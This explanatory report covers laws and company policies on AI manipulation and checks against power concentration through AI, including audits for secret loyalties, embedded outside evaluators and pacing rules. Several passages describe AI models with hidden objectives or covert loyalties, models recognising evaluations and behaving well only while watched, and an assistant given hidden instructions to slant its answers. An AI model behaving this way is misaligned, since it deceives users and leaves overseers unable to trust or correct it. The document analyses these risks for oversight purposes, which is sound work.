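The bans took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

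Few officials were ready to impose such fines. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act included only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026).

Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, had finished its first inspections for forbidden AI practices by September, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Act's first real test concerned incidents at AI laboratories. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 by early December.

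The Commission has also declined to extend the ban to political persuasion for now. In a consultation with 547 responses, slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents proposed new prohibitions. One proposal was to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but the Commission judged that this did not meet the threshold. The Commission decided to monitor AI companions and gather more evidence.

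The additions legislators made to Article 5 in 2026 cover only sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. They have applied since 2 December. Those harms have identifiable victims who can complain, whereas someone whose assistant left out the opposition's tax plan without saying so doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

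### China and the danger of a broad ban

China's rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules set no threshold of significant harm. Providers must send a reminder to people who have used a service for more than two hours without a break, show a pop-up message to those who seem dependent, and intervene in cases of extreme distress. They may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The rules also ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for children, according to the headline of Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

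The rules also forbid using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights and interests. Read literally, this would protect the user whose companion sulks about a protest. But the same list of forbidden activities begins with content that endangers national security or incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, as Xinhua's Chinese-language report shows. An official could therefore punish the provider of a companion that encouraged someone to protest, and might describe protesting as the unreasonable decision.

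The rules exclude tools for answering factual questions, unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The ban on manipulation therefore mostly doesn't cover the general assistants that repeat the official account of Tiananmen Square.

The main difficulty with any law against manipulation is how broadly to define it. A narrow ban like the EU's probably misses most political manipulation, but a broad one lets officials decide which opinions could only come from manipulation. Rules against concealment are safer than rules that depend on whether people made bad decisions, because an investigator can find out who paid for a chatbot and what its hidden instructions are without judging whether its users ended up with the right views.

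Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required anyone who publishes a political advert to disclose that it is one. If the advert is targeted online, they must also explain how, including any use of AI. Targeting requires the explicit consent of the people whose data it uses, and the data must come from them directly. Advertisers may not profile people by sensitive data such as their political opinions, even with consent. These rules would make it much harder for a politician to send different people different promises unnoticed, as one does in Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues' example.

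Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That removed a channel for dark posts, but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters. The regulation is poorly suited to an assistant whose owner slants its ordinary answers, because there may be no separate advert to label.

### American laws on companions

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide.

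California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a similar disclosure if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are children. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Legislators removed the part of an earlier draft that dealt most directly with manipulation, a requirement that operators take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

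Neither law is about politics, so an AI companion could tell its user every three hours that it is a machine and still urge them to stay home on election day.

The US Constitution makes a broader ban difficult. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content, ruling that it probably violated freedom of speech. Free speech rights protect satire and criticism from officials who would call them manipulation, but they also leave the owner of a popular AI assistant largely free to slant its answers.

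### What developers promise

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must do more than Article 5 requires. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition fits political control much better than Article 5 does, because it includes beliefs and doesn't require an injured individual.

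OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) reports.

The companies' own safety frameworks treat manipulation quite differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to the dangers it tracks in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind describes its work in this area as exploratory.

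OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction five months earlier, when the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 version had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI. A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

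There is a reasonable case for this decision. The effects of AI persuasion fade over months, and a voter who has been misled can hear the other side later. A framework designed to stop a model from helping to start a pandemic may also be the wrong way to manage persuasion. But requiring harm to be immediate or irreversible excludes slow damage, and a gradual loss of people's ability to judge their government could be among the worst results of AI persuasion. When OpenAI signed the EU code, it accepted a duty to assess a risk similar to the one it had stopped tracking.

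Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on other dangers, such as weapons and automated AI research, so the company relies mainly on its usage policy and on how it trains its models. Until September 2025, the usage policy banned all campaigning and lobbying. It now bans political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A campaign may ask Claude to draft an honest speech, but not to work out which voters to target with it. OpenAI's policy still forbids political campaigning in general. Anthropic's rule more closely follows the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, but OpenAI's is easier to enforce because a moderator can recognise a campaign leaflet without deciding whether it is fair.

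These usage policies restrict customers, but they don't stop a company from slanting its own assistant. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can also ignore the developer's policy.

### What a test for manipulation can miss

A developer can test whether a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed, so counting manipulative sentences is a poor substitute for measuring effects on people. Results from one subject or country also did not carry over to another.

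Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models in place of human subjects. In one of OpenAI's older tests, a model played a con artist and tried to talk another model into handing over money. This kind of test is cheap enough to repeat for every new version, but a model may be able to fool another model and not a person, or a person and not another model.

Tests that measure average effects can miss manipulation that affects only a few people. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate only the 2 per cent of simulated users who were vulnerable. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of them (0.98 to the power of 50). Even in a very large test, shifting the beliefs of that 2 per cent by 20 points would move the average by only 0.4 points, which most researchers would dismiss as noise. Testers would have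 to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, which raises ethical problems.

A laboratory test also can't easily reproduce two years of friendship with an AI companion. A model that passes may behave differently once an operator has added hidden instructions. According to the Commission's guidelines, an AI system can learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well until it is over. Regulators would learn more by also testing finished products, repeatedly and without warning, from accounts that look like those of ordinary users.

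### Accuracy, labels and warnings

Requiring accuracy is one of the safeguards with the best experimental support. When Costello and colleagues instructed an AI to argue accurately, its case for conspiracy theories became much weaker. But the operator who adds such an instruction can delete it, and true statements can still mislead. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled in consumer law that accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a distorting way. An accuracy law for political speech would also need someone to decide what is accurate, and if the government decides, the law will protect the government's account.

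Disclosure rules are much more common. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required certain systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). How much this helps seems to depend on whether people wanted the conversation. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled staff, but saying at the start that the caller was a machine cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. Those chatbots were much cruder than today's, and people may now be less put off by talking to one.

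Labelling a political message as AI-generated does little to weaken its effect on people who have agreed to read it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The messages shifted views by almost 10 points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them did not significantly change this effect, although more than nine in ten believed the label.

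The two results are compatible. Disclosure gives people a reason to end an unwanted call, but it doesn't help them judge whether an argument is sound. It might therefore do most to limit AI systems that text voters for campaigns, and least to limit assistants and companions, whose users already know they are talking to an AI.

Labelling content as AI-generated can also make people doubt true information. In a 2024 experiment with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi found that readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. A government that controlled the labels could discredit a genuine recording of police violence by labelling it as AI-generated.

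Since 2 December 2026, generative AI systems that were on the EU market before August must also mark their output in a form that other software can detect (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Such marks could help researchers trace propaganda, but readers can't learn from them, or from the visible labels, whose purposes the text serves. A notice that an assistant's operator had told it to favour one party would be far more useful, and would end the concealment that Susser and colleagues consider the core of manipulation. No experiment seems to have tested how much such a notice would protect people.

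General warnings have modest effects. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, the AI changed people's views despite a general warning. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed YouTube users short videos about common manipulation techniques, such as highly emotional language. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5 per cent better at recognising the technique. Such videos are useful against crude propaganda, but the most persuasive AI systems mostly make large numbers of factual claims, which the videos do not teach people to distrust.

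Proof of personhood is meant to stop one operator from posing as thousands of citizens. Each person would receive one digital credential and use it to show websites that a human holds the account, ideally without revealing who. This could make large numbers of fake accounts much more expensive to run, though there is no good field evidence yet of its effect on political manipulation. It would not stop real people from posting what an AI wrote for them, or prevent manipulation by an assistant that is openly a machine. It would also give power to whoever issues the credentials. A government that could refuse a credential to a dissident, or secretly link it to a name, would have a new way to silence its critics.

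## Which checks could keep a few people from gaining unchecked power through AI?

Several checks could make it harder for a few people to gain unchecked power through AI, but those people could often remove the checks. For example, a company that trains its models to refuse unlawful orders can retrain them to obey, and a president who dislikes a regulator may be able to replace its head. The most dependable checks are those that other people control, and few of these exist yet.

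Pettit does not count self-restraint as a limit on power, so for each proposal it matters who would enforce it and who could end it. 80,000 Hours lists most of these proposals but is unsure how much of the problem they would solve, even if governments and companies adopted them all. It knows of only a few dozen people working on the problem.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials can refuse a ruler's orders, and AI systems that replaced them would need to be able to refuse too. One proposal is to train AI to obey the law even when the person in charge wants to break it. Suppose a president tells an AI system at the tax agency to investigate everyone who gave money to the opposition. A system trained only to follow its operator would start investigating, while one trained to obey the law would refuse.

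Having AI refuse unlawful orders would matter most in the armed forces, where AI that obeyed a head of state instead of the law could carry out a coup. Developers would have to build in this refusal, defence ministries would have to insist on it, and courts would have to settle what the law requires. No country appears to require its military AI to refuse unlawful orders.

The law is often unclear, and a court may take months to decide whether an emergency decree is valid. If an AI system assumes every official order is lawful until a court objects, a plotter who moves quickly will succeed, but no army will want a system that stops whenever the law is in doubt. As a compromise, the system could carry out routine orders but wait for a second authority, such as a judge, to approve anything hard to undo, like arresting legislators.

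Governments can also change the law. A Chinese model that refuses to help organise a petition may be following China's rules quite faithfully.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 therefore does not rely on the law alone. It is a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the economy or the armed forces, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic's reasoning resembles La Boétie's, since the company wants Claude's refusals to check power as refusals by soldiers, officials and employees once did.

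To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A president's secret plan to cancel an election is clearly illegitimate by these criteria. The criteria are less useful when power grows through many lawful steps, because a model asked to draft one merger agreement may have no information about the nineteen that came before it.

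Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, so outsiders can compare Claude's conduct with what the company says it wants. OpenAI publishes a similar document. But training may not produce the behaviour a specification describes, and the specification may have gaps. 80,000 Hours suggests that experts should check whether these documents would let a model agree to requests that help with a power grab.

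Anthropic could remove the protection that Claude's refusals provide. The constitution covers Claude models for general use, and the company can train specialised models under other rules. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining. Claude may openly refuse a task, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it. This rule is sensible because a model that fought its developers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement was faulty. But it means that whoever controls Claude's training can take away its refusals. A government could also retrain an open-weight model to obey. Refusals therefore protect people mainly from customers and officials who can use a model but can't retrain it.

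### Audits for secret loyalties

A model's refusals offer little protection if it is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. 80,000 Hours compares such a model to a human spy, who appears to do the job while working for somebody else. If a government let this model run weapons or advise ministers, that person or group could gain power over the government without anyone noticing.

Auditors try to find a model's hidden aims before anyone relies on it. They can question it in many situations, examine its internal activity and search its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. The hidden aim was to exploit flaws in automated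 scoring, and a loyalty to a person that a skilled insider had tried to conceal would probably be harder to find.

An audit that finds nothing is only moderately reassuring. Suppose experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and an audit would detect it 60 per cent of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. With an audit that detects such loyalties 90 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.5 per cent, which is still worrying for a system that commands an army.

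A company's own staff can carry out these audits, but if the AI is loyal to the chief executive, they are investigating their boss. A government could refuse to buy AI for its police or army without an outside audit, though it would also need to confirm that the system it received was the one audited. It could also waive the audit, and would be especially tempted to during a war.

Audits can also find aims that nobody intended a model to have, so companies have a reason to pay for audits even if they don't expect anyone to attempt a coup.

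### Approval, security and whistleblowers

xAI blamed a single employee for hidden instructions that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Companies can reduce the risk of one person making such a change by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training or instructions. If three approvers decided independently, and each had a one in ten chance of going along with an improper change, all three would go along with it only one time in 1,000. But approvers whom the chief executive appoints and can dismiss do not decide independently of the chief executive, so at least one approver should answer to somebody else.

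Approval rules only work if people can't change a model without asking. Companies can limit who has access to their training systems and keep change records that no single person can delete. 80,000 Hours recommends stronger security partly because it would make secret loyalties harder to insert into a model. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect their models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its model weights. Such measures are better at stopping spies and junior employees than at stopping the executives who set the security policy.

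Employees who see executives abusing their position can tell a regulator or a journalist, but they risk losing their jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of them. It mainly covers staff who manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who discovered that an AI assistant secretly favoured its owner's preferred candidate might not be protected.

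Legislators could extend the protection to abuses of power, but the law would still depend on employees witnessing them. If AI takes over most of the work inside AI companies, fewer people will be able to report them.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can look for problems at an AI company without risking a career there. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

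EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

METR has already publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

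Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

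Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic partly answers the doubts about its independence, but it still can't order the company to do anything.

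On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The evaluators can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

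Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's investigation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that the investigation now covered only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

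Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the limits of its work. Every evaluator should insist on this right, because otherwise a company could narrow an investigation and still present it as a full one.

So far, evaluators mainly study the models and the companies' safeguards. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, which might reveal some secret loyalties. No company appears to have invited outsiders to check whether its own leaders are using AI to gain political power.

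### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Evaluators stay only as long as the companies want them there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making their access compulsory as part of a law on the most capable models, known as frontier models. The plan has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
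- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's release or its training.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build its successors.
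- The law would also limit how fast AI advances across the industry.

Amodei's plan is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, but it would also make it harder for one company to gain a decisive lead in secret. If every company had to wait, AI would improve more slowly, so a rival a few months behind the leader would have a smaller gap in capability to close. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which it could drop at any time.

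No government has yet made the plan law. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) found in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it.

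David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the companies it was supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million.

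How serious this problem is depends on which models the law covers. If it covers only frontier models, most small developers won't have to pay. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out, so there would be pressure to extend the rules to them.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives another reason for suspicion, that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing every company equally could keep the leader in front. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, though it does not make the proposed rules wrong.

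The plan could also give the government too much power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says two of its parts together come close to "a license to train". A president who controlled the agency could refuse permission to a company whose assistant criticised the government, and approve a friendlier company.

Amodei recognises this danger and wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals would help, provided the courts were independent. Amodei would also let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, so that state oversight would remain if a president weakened federal oversight. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day, calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities. According to Parekh, the proposal does not specify who would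 enforce those limits.

### Spreading access and control

Other proposals would prevent any one person, company or government from having a monopoly on powerful AI.

| Proposal | What it would block | Who would enforce it | How someone could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models for legislatures, courts and auditors | A company or president having much better AI than those overseeing them | Legislators, through laws and budgets | The supplier could withdraw access |
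| Contracts that divide control of government AI | One official commanding it alone | Purchasing agencies and courts | The government could change the terms or the supplier |
| Competition policy | One company buying or shutting out its rivals | Competition authorities and courts | Political appointees could drop cases |
| Open weights | A company or government cutting people off from AI | Nobody, once people have copies | Developers could stop releasing models, or governments could ban them |
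| Transparency duties | Companies hiding what their AI can do and how they use it | Regulators and courts | A national law could override state laws |

Legislators need access to AI companies' internal models because these are stronger than the models available to the public. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A committee that can use only public models may be questioning a company that gets much better advice from its own. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing models that are too dangerous for general release with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. These bodies should use models from more than one company, because a model may favour its maker.

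A contract for government AI could require officials from two branches of government to approve certain uses, and let a court inspect the records. Governments seldom publish such contracts in full, so it is hard to tell how many contain terms like these. A government that classified its contract could also remove the safeguards without outsiders knowing.

Competition authorities can already block mergers between AI companies. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which two companies want to merge, which would give them control of 60 per cent of the computing power that American AI uses. The president tries to stop them, but AI systems built by one of the companies warn of economic collapse, and the president's proposal fails. In that story the authorities have the legal power to act but rely on one of the companies for advice.

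Running a model takes chips, so open weights do more to preserve access to information than to give citizens an AI workforce like a government's. 80,000 Hours also recommends building data centres in several democracies, which would make it harder for one country to control the supply of computing power.

Governments have made the most progress on transparency. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier AI much as they regulate aircraft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they disagree on definitions and scope. It warns that such seemingly small disagreements have often held up legislation.

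State laws are also vulnerable to federal action. According to Parekh, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws about a year ago, but states have continued to act.

### Tools for reasoning and organising

A transparency law helps only if somebody understands what a company has disclosed. AI tools could help people trace a claim to its source, follow a complicated bill or find others who share their concerns. Hadshar has argued that such tools would do much to prevent power concentration, in response to people who doubt it. The case is deliberately one-sided, and Hadshar expects others to argue the opposite.

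Control of information has played an important part in coups and in the decline of democracies. Some research finds that freedom of expression and the freedom to organise are usually lost first, though other scholars put the steps in a different order. Hadshar also argues that if everyone understood their own interests, leaders could not win most referendums or legislative votes to expand their power unless the change really did benefit the majority.

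One objection is that understanding may come too late. A president with enough power could act first and leave the public to accept the result, or work with powerful companies against the public interest. Hadshar accepts that both are possible, but asks why people who understood their interests would not have seen the danger coming and organised against it.

People might see a power grab coming but be unable to organise against it, like the lovers of liberty La Boétie described under the sultan. A tool that helped people coordinate might therefore be more useful than one that only checked facts. Suppose 100,000 workers would each strike against a cancelled election, but only if the other 99,999 did too. A tool could collect their promises in private and announce the strike once enough people had signed. The government would have a strong reason to ban the tool or seize the list of names.

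Some evidence supports the educational part of Hadshar's case. In experiments, AI has reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and taught young voters about politics. But researchers invited those people to take part, and citizens who ignore politics may also ignore the tools. No experiment appears to have tested whether such tools help people resist a real abuse of power. Whoever runs a popular reasoning tool could also slant it, so people would need several to choose from.

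### How checks can backfire

Oversight that restrains companies can also give a government more power. Suppose a company's leaders have a 4 per cent chance of seizing power and a government's leaders have a 2 per cent chance, for a total of 6 per cent. A new agency cuts the company's chance to 1 per cent, but the agency's control over AI raises the government's chance to 4 per cent, so the total falls only to 5 per cent. If the government's chance had risen to 6 per cent, the agency would have increased the total to 7 per cent.

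Nobody knows the real figures, but some forms of oversight carry less of this danger than others. An agency that can inspect companies and publish what it finds gains less power than one that can also decide who may train a model. If a country needs the stronger kind of agency, it could divide that agency's power. For example, the agency might have to convince a court before it could stop a company's training run, and the legislature might receive the same evidence as the president.

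Giving everyone access to powerful AI would restrain both companies and governments, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each organisation that has it runs a 0.1 per cent chance each year of misusing it or letting it leak. The chance of at least one misuse or leak in a year is about 1 per cent if ten organisations have the model, but it is almost certain to happen if 10,000 do. Ten organisations may be enough to prevent a monopoly, as long as they are independent of one another. Models without such capabilities can be shared much more widely.

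Warning people about power concentration can backfire. 80,000 Hours points out that publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to act before their rivals do. It therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency measures, over detailed accounts of how someone might take control.
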